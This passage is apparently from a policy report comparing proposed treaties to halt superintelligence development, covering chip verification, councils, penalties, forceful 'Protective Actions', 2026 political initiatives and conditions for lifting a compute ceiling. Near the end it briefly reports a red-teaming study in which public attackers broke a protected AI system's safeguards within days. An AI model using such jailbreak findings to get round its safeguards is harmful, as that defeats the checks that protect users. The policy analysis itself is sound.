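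Special hardware could also keep a rival government from copying a developer's weights and keep the developer from seeing the government's tests. With Confidential Computing, a security feature in some chips, both sides can put encrypted data into a program they have approved, and the program releases only an agreed result, such as a pass or a fail. The UK's AI safety institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions, so a treaty between rivals would need stronger ones.

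Scher and colleagues base their timetable on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues, who estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state. Less secure versions might be ready in months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025, so they still expected development to take two to five years. Putting the controls into use might then take four years if manufacturers had to build new chips. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two years if authorities already knew where the chips were. In total, the work would take about three to seven years with adapted chips and six to nine with new ones.

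Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the monitored sites or keep the chips switched off. MIRI's draft allows only 120 days to move chips into those sites, so the agreement would probably depend on human inspectors for its first several years.

Better devices at known sites would not solve the main worry, which is hidden chips and training spread over many sites. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that operators describe their work accurately, testing whether that work follows the rules, accounting for all computing at known sites, and finding unknown ones. Someone who wants to cheat will choose the task that inspectors do worst, so the chance of detection is roughly

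the smallest of p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄,

where each p is the chance of catching a violation at one task. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations at known sites but only 30 per cent at hidden ones, the whole system is only about 30 per cent effective. Raising the 90 to 99 would change nothing. A separate source with a 40 per cent chance of exposing a hidden site would raise the total to 58 per cent, provided it did not fail in the same cases. This is a strong argument for spending money on intelligence and whistleblower schemes as well as on secure chips.

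The study is also about projects that use thousands of chips over several months. At the rate used earlier, 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's Strict Threshold. The study's methods would therefore suit a licensing rule like ControlAI's, which begins at 10^25 FLOP, better than MIRI's ban.

Baker and colleagues chose this scale partly to avoid intruding on small users. They doubt that states could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely as chips and algorithms improve, but they see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems and give societies time to prepare before the same abilities spread. Governments that wanted more time could also control chip production and, perhaps, research experiments that use a lot of compute.

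## Institutions, penalties and action against states that refuse

After a forbidden training run is detected, someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and someone has to make the developer, or the government behind it, give up the project.

### Who would be in charge

The draft by Scher and colleagues puts an Executive Council at the top. The council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints the head of the coalition's technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. The United States and China are the first members and pay for the organisation. Both must agree before the council can take any new step, and either can veto a decision by the technical body. The council can admit other members, or let selected governments join its debates and see sensitive information. A country that only signs the agreement takes on its obligations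 but gets no vote.

Scher and colleagues think that no agreement would work without both the United States and China, and that a small council can change the rules faster. MIRI's earlier draft, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a body more like a United Nations agency. All members would meet at least once a year and have one vote each. Five of the 15 council seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten to elected countries from different regions. If the whole council were present, eight members could approve a challenge inspection or find that a country had broken the treaty, even if the United States and China both objected. This would give smaller countries more protection but give the United States and China, whose consent matters most, less reason to sign.

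*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, first proposes national regulators that are largely independent of politicians. Its second phase adds international institutions, including a commission to oversee the rules, a tribunal to settle disputes and a joint research laboratory called GUARD.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the loosest structure, since Scholefield and colleagues would have a network of AI safety institutes oversee the audits and order any pause. Most of these institutes belong to national governments.

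The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal, would divide the work more finely. A council would make the main political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would set standards and monitor states, and a separate mechanism would settle disputes. In MIRI's draft, the council that makes policy also judges whether a country has broken the rules.

### A secret training run inside the agreement

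Suppose a company in a member country is using 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's Strict Threshold, to train a model that can do AI research, without its government's knowledge. Under MIRI's draft, once the government discovers the run, it must halt and report it, and the company can resume only with the technical body's approval.

A run that the government itself supports is much harder to deal with. If another member learns of it, perhaps from its intelligence service or a whistleblower, it sends its concern to the accused government, the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. The accused government must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the council to help settle the matter or to order a challenge inspection. The draft sets no deadline for the council's decision.

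The draft assumes that any unauthorised development above the training limits aims at superintelligence. The accuser would therefore not have to prove what the model was for, and a government could not defend itself by saying that it only wanted a research assistant. But the assumption would not apply if a government automated research with an existing model and no large training run. The accuser would then need evidence that the research itself was forbidden.

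If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, the draft's term for measures ranging from sabotage to air strikes. The draft also allows for chips that the council could switch off remotely if it cannot verify compliance, although engineers would first have to make such controls secure.

Scher and colleagues took this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives an accused state ten days to respond. They halved the period because AI moves quickly, and think it may still be too long. At the rate used earlier, 100,000 H100s could finish the run in 28 hours, before the accused government had to acknowledge the complaint. With 1,000 H100s, the run would take four months, which leaves time for an inspection. The procedure therefore suits small hidden sites better than huge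 ones, where the agreement depends on inspectors already being there when the run begins.

It also fails if the accused is the United States or China, because no rule makes a council member step aside when its own conduct is in question. The other country would still have its own intelligence and could take Protective Actions without the council's permission. Deterrence would therefore do more than any ruling to hold the two countries most able to automate AI research to the agreement.

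*A Narrow Path* gives regulators more direct powers over the same run. A national regulator could shut it down, permanently revoke the company's licence, dismiss the team and prosecute individuals. The regulator would not need to negotiate with another country, so it could act as soon as it knew about the run. But if the government supported the project, the regulator would be of little use, and the case would move to the commission and the tribunal, which would need other governments to enforce their decisions.

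One reader of *A Narrow Path* doubted that the plan's emergency shutdown would be quick enough, because the cloud provider or AI developer that operates it would lose money by using it. The reader suggested letting the regulator control the shutdown and companies sue for damages if it was needless, then concluded that something similar is probably part of the plan once chips have suitable controls built in.

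Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the run might not be a violation, since crossing the compute threshold leads only to audits. The developer would be in breach if it hid the model from the auditors or continued after the institutes had ruled against the run. The developer's government would then have to stop the work. If it refused, the institutes could publish their finding, but only other states could pressure the government.

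| | MIRI's draft | *A Narrow Path* | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the run | Technical body, other governments, whistleblowers | National regulator | Auditors and safety institutes |
| Who rules on it | Executive Council, by consensus | National regulator, or the tribunal in a dispute | Safety institutes |
| What follows | Monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, Protective Actions | Shutdown, loss of licence, prosecution, dissolution of the company | The developer's government must stop development |
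| How fast | Five days for an explanation, then no deadline | At once, if the regulator is willing | Depends on the length of the audit |
| Main weakness | The United States and China can each block a ruling | A government may support the project | A government may protect its own company |

### Penalties for companies and individuals

An international agreement mostly binds governments, so each country would need its own laws to punish developers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the most specific penalties among the proposals, including the dissolution of companies and up to 20 years in prison.

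These penalties are severe enough to worry an executive, but a prosecutor would struggle to use them against someone for building a superintelligence, because the Act's definition is so hard to apply. Proving that a company had trained a new model during the Act's pause would be far easier, so extending the same penalties to breaches of the pause would deter automated research much more strongly.

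*A Narrow Path* also allows a regulator to dissolve a company in extreme cases and auction its assets. An AI company's most valuable assets may be its model weights and training code, and selling them would pass the danger on to the buyer. The regulator would have to exclude them from the auction and secure or destroy them.

Scher and colleagues leave the exact penalties for forbidden research to each country, but require them to fit the offence and be strong enough to deter others. They note that the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 punished unauthorised disclosure of nuclear secrets with fines and imprisonment. They also suggest that countries consider extending the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. Such a charge would be hard to apply to someone who made one improvement to a training method without knowing how others would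 use it.

### A state outside the agreement

A project could also be in a country that never signed the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years, so an agreement between the two would only postpone the problem.

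The draft starts with trade restrictions, under which members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a country outside the agreement. Sales of non-AI chips to that country would also need approval if the chips were made with a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one. Many everyday products contain such chips, so frequent refusals could do the country considerable economic harm. People there could still rent AI chips in member states over the internet, because inspectors would be monitoring those chips. The coalition could later cut off this access too, as well as access to AI models.

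Such controls have precedents. During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated limits on sales of semiconductors and other goods to communist states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts trade in nuclear technology, and the United States controls exports of advanced AI chips.

Export controls work slowly against a country that already has chips. They would stop the country from replacing or expanding its stock, but it could keep training on the chips it has, which typically last a few years. A training run on 10,000 H100s could reach MIRI's Strict Threshold in 28 hours. Treaty members could also impose economic sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. Each of the council's five permanent members has a veto, so a country allied with one of them might escape UN sanctions.

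The other two plans have less direct ways to deal with a state that does not join. The second phase of *A Narrow Path* aims partly to keep rogue development, including by states, from undermining the system, but its commission and tribunal would have little power over a government that did not recognise them. Safety institutes under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty could not require an audit of a model in a country that had not joined.

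### Protective Actions

If these measures fail, Article XII of MIRI's draft allows members to use force. Scher and colleagues reason that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every country, so self-defence may require action before anyone has built it. A member may act if it has credible evidence that a state or other group is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, or is about to. The member may then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips, disable facilities or destroy hardware by military means. The target can be another member or a non-member.

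The article has several safeguards against misuse:

- Force is a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians where practicable.
- The attacker may not use it to gain territory or resources, change a government or pursue wider military aims.
- A public statement must explain the purpose, name the targets and set out the conditions for stopping.
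- The action must end once the coalition certifies that the work has stopped, the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, or the attacker concludes that the threat is over.
- The Executive Council reviews every action and can punish one that broke these rules.

In return, members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions.

These rules would limit the United States and China, which lead the coalition, less than most other members. The review comes after the attack, and either country could block an unfavourable finding about its own attack, just as it could block one about its own training runs. Any member may act on its own judgement of the evidence, so two hostile neighbours could each use the article to justify attacking the other. The emergency exception is also wide, since a training run that takes a day could always count as an emergency.

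A state outside the agreement has not promised to accept an attack without retaliating. The legal basis for attacking it is also open to dispute. Article XII relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

Automated research also weakens the evidence. A government could show others a satellite picture of a large undeclared data centre. But if AI agents were doing forbidden research on ordinary chips, the government might have only an informant's account, and few allies would support an air strike on that basis.

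### The nuclear record

Scher and colleagues often refer to nuclear weapons. They treat earlier agreements as proof that governments can adopt such measures, but not as a guarantee that the measures would work for AI.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear powers low. It did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, or North Korea, which signed and later left, from getting the bomb. Many people would still call that a good result for a nuclear treaty. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so they cannot accept even one country building one.

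Detection worked better than enforcement in North Korea. International inspectors learned from intelligence reports that the country was producing undeclared plutonium, and they demanded a special inspection. North Korea tested a weapon in 2006 anyway, and UN sanctions have not made it give up its programme. The parties to an AI treaty could similarly find a secret project and be unable to end it.

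The case of Iran involves almost every measure in Article XII. The Security Council imposed sanctions, most of which ended after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. Before that, the United States and Israel had reportedly used a computer worm called Stuxnet to wreck many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. In June 2025, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. The case shows that governments will use sabotage and force to delay a dangerous technology, but may have to do so repeatedly.

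Scher and colleagues cite two events in Iraq as precedents. A UN commission oversaw the destruction of Iraq's most dangerous weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq's failure to cooperate with inspectors led to a bombing campaign in 1998. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over stockpiles of banned weapons that nobody found afterwards, a warning that states can act on faulty evidence. Article XII would forbid invading a country to change its government, but it could not prevent an honest mistake about what a data centre was doing.

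Late enforcement is also less useful against AI than against nuclear weapons. Bombing a centrifuge plant forces a country to rebuild it, but copies of a finished AI model may survive elsewhere after a strike destroys a data centre's chips. If that model can already do AI research, the government can continue the work with a small number of chips in another building. Protective Actions would therefore have to come before training ended, when the evidence is weakest.

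### The danger of war

Scher and colleagues answer that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty permits. Stating the consequences in advance should make a government less likely to start a forbidden project, and written limits should make any attack less destructive. They also think members could usually shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby, so their draft does not require data centres to be far from cities.

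This is persuasive for a small country with one large data centre and no powerful allies. It is much less persuasive for a nuclear-armed state such as the United States or China, which might not believe the threat or might retaliate if someone carried it out. A clause telling those two states not to treat attacks on their data centres as provocation would probably not hold in a crisis.

The acceptable risk of war depends on how likely disaster is without enforcement. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify drastic measures. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, or expects superintelligence to be controllable, would think Article XII creates a serious risk of war to prevent an unlikely disaster.

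Governments could reduce the need for force by preparing milder ways to stop a project. One proposal would place most of the computing power for frontier AI in a few monitored facilities that an international organisation and individual states could halt. States would use shared off-switches first and act alone only in extreme cases. Using an off-switch is far less likely to start a war than a missile strike, but it works only on chips the organisation already controls.

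### Regulators without independence

One critic of *A Narrow Path* concluded that it assumes a kind of regulator China does not have. Chinese agencies can come under pressure from the national leadership, local officials and the companies they oversee. An agency might begin by ignoring a small breach, such as an under-reported training run, and end up helping a favoured laboratory hide a dangerous model.

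Local governments could undermine enforcement even if the national regulator were strict. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Provincial officials could similarly protect an AI laboratory that brings investment and prestige.

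The critic does not think this rules out an agreement. China's nuclear regulators also work inside ministries led by the Communist Party, yet they cooperate with international inspectors and have a good reputation. A treaty could therefore require competence, openness and outside checks instead of independence. Stronger control from Beijing might also stop local officials from protecting companies.

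It would not help if Beijing itself decided to cheat. The critic expects that temptation to grow as China learns to make its own advanced chips, because China would then lose less if other countries cut off supplies. The same reasoning applies to the United States, which the critic suggests may be a bigger obstacle to AI governance now. An American regulator could also come under pressure to let a leading company stay ahead.

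MIRI's draft depends less on the honesty of any one regulator than *A Narrow Path* does, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve monitored runs. *A Narrow Path* could adopt the same rule, but its regulators would then have to let a rival's inspectors into their most advanced laboratories.

### Surveillance and authoritarian rule

A government that knows where every large group of chips is, what the chips are running and where each leading AI researcher works could abuse that knowledge. It might shut down a newspaper's servers on the pretext of an inspection, or question a scientist who had criticised it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

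Supporters of these plans reply that continuing the race would be worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Supporters add that governments already run surveillance programmes, inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research. Shared international control, narrow legal powers and openness about how those powers are used could limit abuse. MIRI has already removed one intrusive measure. Its earlier draft allowed officials to monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs, but its newer draft mentions only their jobs.

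The comparison depends on how close superintelligence is. Concentrated private control is an urgent danger if superintelligence is a few years away. If it is many decades away, people would live under the monitoring system throughout, and a government hostile to its critics might inherit that system. The promised safeguards would also be weakest in countries without independent courts. The Executive Council must protect whistleblowers and their associates from their own governments, but it has no such duty to other citizens.

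### The joint laboratory

A reader of *A Narrow Path* described GUARD as a single large project with a ban on competitors. Such a laboratory could end the race between companies, because nobody else could legally compete. But it would also gather the best researchers and the most capable models in one institution, and the governments that controlled it might try to use it against everyone else.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would limit this danger by dividing AI into levels of risk. Only the joint laboratory could develop and run very high-risk systems, and even the laboratory could not develop systems that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. Someone would still have to decide a planned model's risk level before the laboratory trained it.

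The reader suggested that GUARD could sell shares in itself and subscriptions to its models. This might raise money and win support from industry, but shareholders would then have a reason to demand more capable models sooner. Even though GUARD would have no competitors, that demand could recreate some of the pressure the plan is meant to remove.

Scher and colleagues do not include a joint laboratory in their halt, because international control would not by itself solve the alignment problem. Automated research strengthens their case. If a joint laboratory such as GUARD followed the rule against AIs improving AIs, it would have to rely on human researchers, and a secret project using AI agents might overtake it. If GUARD were exempt, it would be the only place where AI systems could legally build their successors, and anyone who stole one of its models could use it to do the same elsewhere.

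## How an agreement would begin and how it would end

By December 2026 no government had accepted a compute ceiling, so any agreement would have to start from open competition between companies and between states. It would also need a rule for ending, because a halt that nobody could lift would block safe AI as well as dangerous AI.

### Two routes to a halt

In an appendix to their draft, Scher and colleagues describe six stages that could lead from the present to the full agreement and beyond it. They call the sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

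1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They renounce certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, financial systems or elections. Both countries start tracking chips and researching ways to verify limits.
2. Officials set up secure lines of communication and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware but not the weights or algorithms. Each country warns the other before a very large training run.
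3. The two governments negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test whether they can verify how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. During the halt, researchers work on alignment, and governments prepare for problems such as unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely, using what it has learned.

The order of the stages follows the history of arms control, where rivals have tended to build confidence before accepting limits. But the first three stages would not stop a company from training a larger model or having AI agents do its research. Scher and colleagues set no dates for the stages. If the first three took a year each and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run at the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7×10^25 FLOP using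 today's methods. That is more compute than GPT-4 took. Negotiators would have to lower the threshold or accept stronger models than MIRI had in mind when it chose the number.

The early stages would still save time later. Secure controls on chips may take two to five years to develop, so engineers could begin before anyone agrees to a limit. Tracking chips early also leaves fewer to find afterwards. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They also list steps that need no treaty, such as setting up hotlines between the two governments, sharing the locations of large data centres, and assigning an American agency to study how automated AI research would affect national security.

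*A Narrow Path* instead puts national laws before international institutions. A country can pass a law without its rival's consent, but if it halts alone, it gives up its lead. Scher and colleagues put the American lead over China at about six months, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts it at around seven. An American government that followed *A Narrow Path* would therefore have about half a year to bring China in before losing its lead. MIRI's sequence avoids that risk but lets the race continue during the talks. A government could combine the two approaches by passing a law now that takes effect once its main rival adopts a matching one.

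### What states would gain by joining

Scher and colleagues expect almost every other country to follow if the United States and China lead. Members could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In the second stage they could also pool resources, so that each would benefit from AI without paying for a full programme of its own. Governments that still refused to join could face economic sanctions. Within its own country, each government could buy chips from their owners, or let the owners keep them and subsidise the electricity at a monitored site.

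These offers suit countries that are behind in AI. The United States would give up the most, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of its technological lead as a drawback of their plan. In return, it would get protection from a superintelligence built elsewhere, a veto in the Executive Council and the right to use its own intelligence services to check on China. How much that is worth depends on how dangerous a president thinks superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

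Proponents of a halt also hope to win over governments that do not expect AI to escape control. A halt would delay mass unemployment, limit the help AI could give to people who want to make biological weapons, and reduce the chance that one country's sudden advance frightens another into attacking first. A coalition of governments that signed for different reasons might be hard to hold together later, because its members would disagree about which problem had to be solved before the halt could end.

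### What governments and companies did in 2026

Companies and their employees raised the subject before most governments did. In June, Anthropic warned about AI self-improvement and called for an option to slow down. The Future of Life Institute responded that "we are approaching a runaway to superintelligence". Creating an option to slow down would prepare for a slowdown without committing anyone to a compute ceiling or a limit on self-improvement.

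The same is true of *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. This request is close to the first of MIRI's stages and concerns the activity that most worries the treaty drafters. The more modest bill written in response, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have NIST, the US standards agency, track AI self-improvement. That would help supply the measurements a conditional treaty needs but would not restrict anyone.

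In September, heads of government added their own appeal, the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It calls for mandatory tests before deployment, shared reports of serious incidents and possibly a new international institution. When the President of Finland published it on 21 September, it had 22 signatures, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included the Netherlands, which makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had signed, including the United States, China, Britain and France. The call remained open for others to endorse. It sets no compute ceiling or limit on self-improvement, and it asks governments not to widen the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI. MIRI's plan offers shared infrastructure to address that concern.

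Brakel called the leaders' ideas "excellent first steps" but wanted more. He repeated an appeal by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, for countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. He also wanted governments to invest in verification hardware so that a later agreement could include both China and the United States.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further than any of these, since it would bind companies by law. Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the bill on 3 September and its sponsors introduced it on 23 September, though press accounts differ on the date. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* says he introduced it on 3 September, but his office's release that day describes "forthcoming legislation". When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, Roll Call reported that it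 did not yet have a number. Their second release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says they introduced it "today" and links to the text.

The second release is also much clearer about automated research. In it, Casar says the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which amounts to a limit on self-improvement. The sponsors' releases don't mention a compute ceiling, but the temporary pause would stop all frontier training.

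An earlier bill that Sanders introduced on 25 March, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would restrict hardware by blocking new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. It would slow the growth of computing power but not limit the size of training runs, so existing sites could still train models far above MIRI's Strict Threshold.

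Like *A Narrow Path*, both bills would restrain the United States before any other country had agreed to stop. Casar acknowledged to reporters that people in the technology industry and elsewhere oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The Act would address this objection by having the new AI department work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Sanders had already asked President Trump and President Xi in May to make progress towards such a treaty, in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. In September he compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Los Angeles Times reported.

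On the television programme *Meet the Press* on 27 September, Khanna proposed that the United States and China ban recursively self-improving AI and monitor the leading laboratories, according to the news agency IANS. A working group of technologists from both countries would draft the common safeguards. He thinks China has reason to agree because a closed society has more to fear from AI that nobody controls. He did not mention a compute ceiling. Khanna also said that nobody can build such systems yet. That would make a ban easier to negotiate, since neither side would have to give anything up, but only if the treaty bans just the complete self-improvement loop. A ban on AI that does much of the research would affect work that the companies already do.

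President Trump rejected the whole approach, telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Roll Call adds that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described a race in which the United States was far ahead of China. His domestic policy relies on voluntary cooperation. An order he signed in June lets developers share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

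At their summit later that week, however, Trump and Xi agreed to begin a dialogue on the risks of AI. This is the only step of 2026 that involves both governments MIRI's plan depends on. It sets no limits, and talks between officials are only the beginning of what MIRI's first two stages require. Still, a president who refuses to slow his country's companies can have reasons to discuss accidents, and those talks could lead to tools for verification.

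The newest proposals come from AI companies. In November, Pachocki of OpenAI suggested a shared limit based on how well models predict text, and Amodei of Anthropic suggested a legal waiting period before a new model may improve its successors.

| 2026 | Initiative | Position on the two limits |
|---|---|---|
| March | Sanders's data-centre bill | Neither, but it would slow the growth of hardware |
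| June | Anthropic's call for an option to slow down | Neither |
| July | *Pacing the Frontier* | Neither, but it asks for tools to pace automated research |
| September | *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | Neither |
| September | Türk and the Future of Life Institute | Limit on self-improvement |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Limit on self-improvement, with a temporary pause |
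| September | Khanna's proposed treaty | Limit on self-improvement |
| September | American and Chinese dialogue | Neither |
| September | Trump's speech to the UN | Opposed to restraint |
| November | Pachocki's proposal | Neither, but it sets a limit on capability |
| November | Amodei's waiting period | Delay between rounds of self-improvement |

The politicians share the treaty drafters' worry about self-improvement, but none of their initiatives, as the sponsors describe them, endorses a compute ceiling. "AI that builds AI" is much easier to explain to voters than 10^24 FLOP, and a limit on it would let companies keep their large models. Such a limit is also much harder to verify than a compute ceiling. A treaty like Khanna's would depend on inspectors inside the laboratories and would have no other safeguard against a project the inspectors did not know about.

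### When the ceiling could rise

Scher and colleagues set no end date and leave the details of lifting the restrictions open. They suggest that governments might lift them when alignment research has solved problems for years, experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models. Governments might also require a cautious AI project under global monitoring, and political leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

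Members would hold a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council could amend the agreement, and it decides by consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the main restrictions in place even after the other had concluded that AI was safe. Scher and colleagues count this as protection against pressure to weaken the rules. But a government could also use its veto simply because it expected to lose the AI race once the restrictions were lifted.

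*A Narrow Path* proposes a fixed period of 20 years instead. With a fixed period, negotiators don't have to define safety before anyone understands it, but the science may not be ready when the period ends.

Finke describes ending a halt in steps. The parties start with a ceiling on training compute and raise it whenever they meet a "relaxation condition". A "termination condition" ends the agreement for good, though raising the ceiling far enough has the same effect. Small steps let researchers study each new generation of models before the next one.

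The steps would be larger than they look if algorithms improved in the meantime. Suppose the parties raise the ceiling by a factor of k after t years, and algorithms improve g-fold each year. The effective increase is

k × g^t.

If algorithmic progress triples efficiency each year, raising the ceiling tenfold after two years has the effect of a 90-fold rise. To limit the effective rise to tenfold, the parties would have to leave the ceiling almost unchanged, because algorithms alone would have contributed a ninefold gain. They would therefore need to agree on an estimate of algorithmic progress before each decision.

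Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy means the condition reflects the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents try to keep it from being met. Verifiability means everyone can tell when it has been met. Sovereignty means a state keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind, and precedent means earlier treaties have used the condition successfully. For governments that fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

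| Condition for raising the ceiling | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
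| Conditions specified later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

A fixed period like the 20 years in *A Narrow Path* scores well on every criterion except accuracy, which Finke considers most important. Developers who expected the limit to expire could also spend the last years preparing for a sudden expansion. MIRI's conditions mostly fall under preparedness, Finke's term for safety research together with society's ability to cope. They are more accurate than a fixed period, but someone has to decide when experts have reached a consensus. A council of experts could make that decision, but a government might not accept its verdict if the scientists were more or less cautious than the government.

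Negotiators could also ask for particular scientific results, and Finke describes three kinds. Researchers might prove mathematically that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, or at least calculate an upper limit on the probability that it will. They might identify all the concepts a model uses internally and show that these explain its behaviour. Or a capable model might withstand a determined attempt to make it misbehave.

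One experiment shows that a test of the last kind could be misleading. Zou and colleagues paid people to attack a protected AI system for a total of 3,000 hours, and no tester obtained harmful answers in all ten test cases. When they opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the paid test would have raised its ceiling because of a defence that soon failed. Finke considers none of the three kinds of result sufficient alone.

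Finke proposes starting the halt before writing the conditions, because nobody can yet write good ones. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. These would need the parties' agreement. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. Finke adapts the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states promised to study the ozone layer before they promised to protect it. Under Finke's plan, however, the limits on AI would apply during the study.

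If governments disagree, the halt continues under MIRI's draft but ends under Finke's plan after five years, or seven with the extension. A government that wanted to resume the race under Finke's plan would only have to reject every proposed condition and wait. Finke accepts this because states can leave treaties anyway, and they are more likely to sign one that does not bind them forever.

### Leaving before the halt ends

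Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their termination clauses mainly cover early withdrawal by one state, and states have rarely used them. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention or the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Only the United States has invoked the exit clause of the Paris climate agreement, and it has done so twice. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most recently in 2003, and other countries still dispute whether that was valid. But a single withdrawal can end a treaty between a few powers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had only two parties, ended when the United States left in 2002, and the Washington Naval Treaty ended after Japan gave notice.

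MIRI's draft allows a country to withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Unlike earlier treaties, it would require the departing country to remove its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory, or destroy them, while inspectors watched. After withdrawing, the country could still be a target of the draft's Protective Actions.

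A year's notice of withdrawal gives other countries time to respond only if the departing country respects the limits throughout that year. A country that wants to leave to build superintelligence is the least likely to do so. It would already have the chips, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs only hours to break the Strict Threshold. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options for parties who worry about this. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that could shut the clusters down permanently, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Important data centres could also be located in third countries, which could seize them.

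Finke recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal because of a different fear, that a country outside the agreement could obtain enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and start building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free to respond before the data centre was finished. Finke based the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

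The calculation depends on a high ceiling, since Finke assumes that a run at the limit fills a large data centre. At MIRI's ceiling, 1,000 H100s in an existing building could finish the run in 12 days. Four months would then be far too slow to keep ahead of an outsider. With a low ceiling, members would have to rely on export controls and enforcement against outsiders, and a short notice period would mainly help a member that wanted to leave.

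### Whether a short pause would be enough

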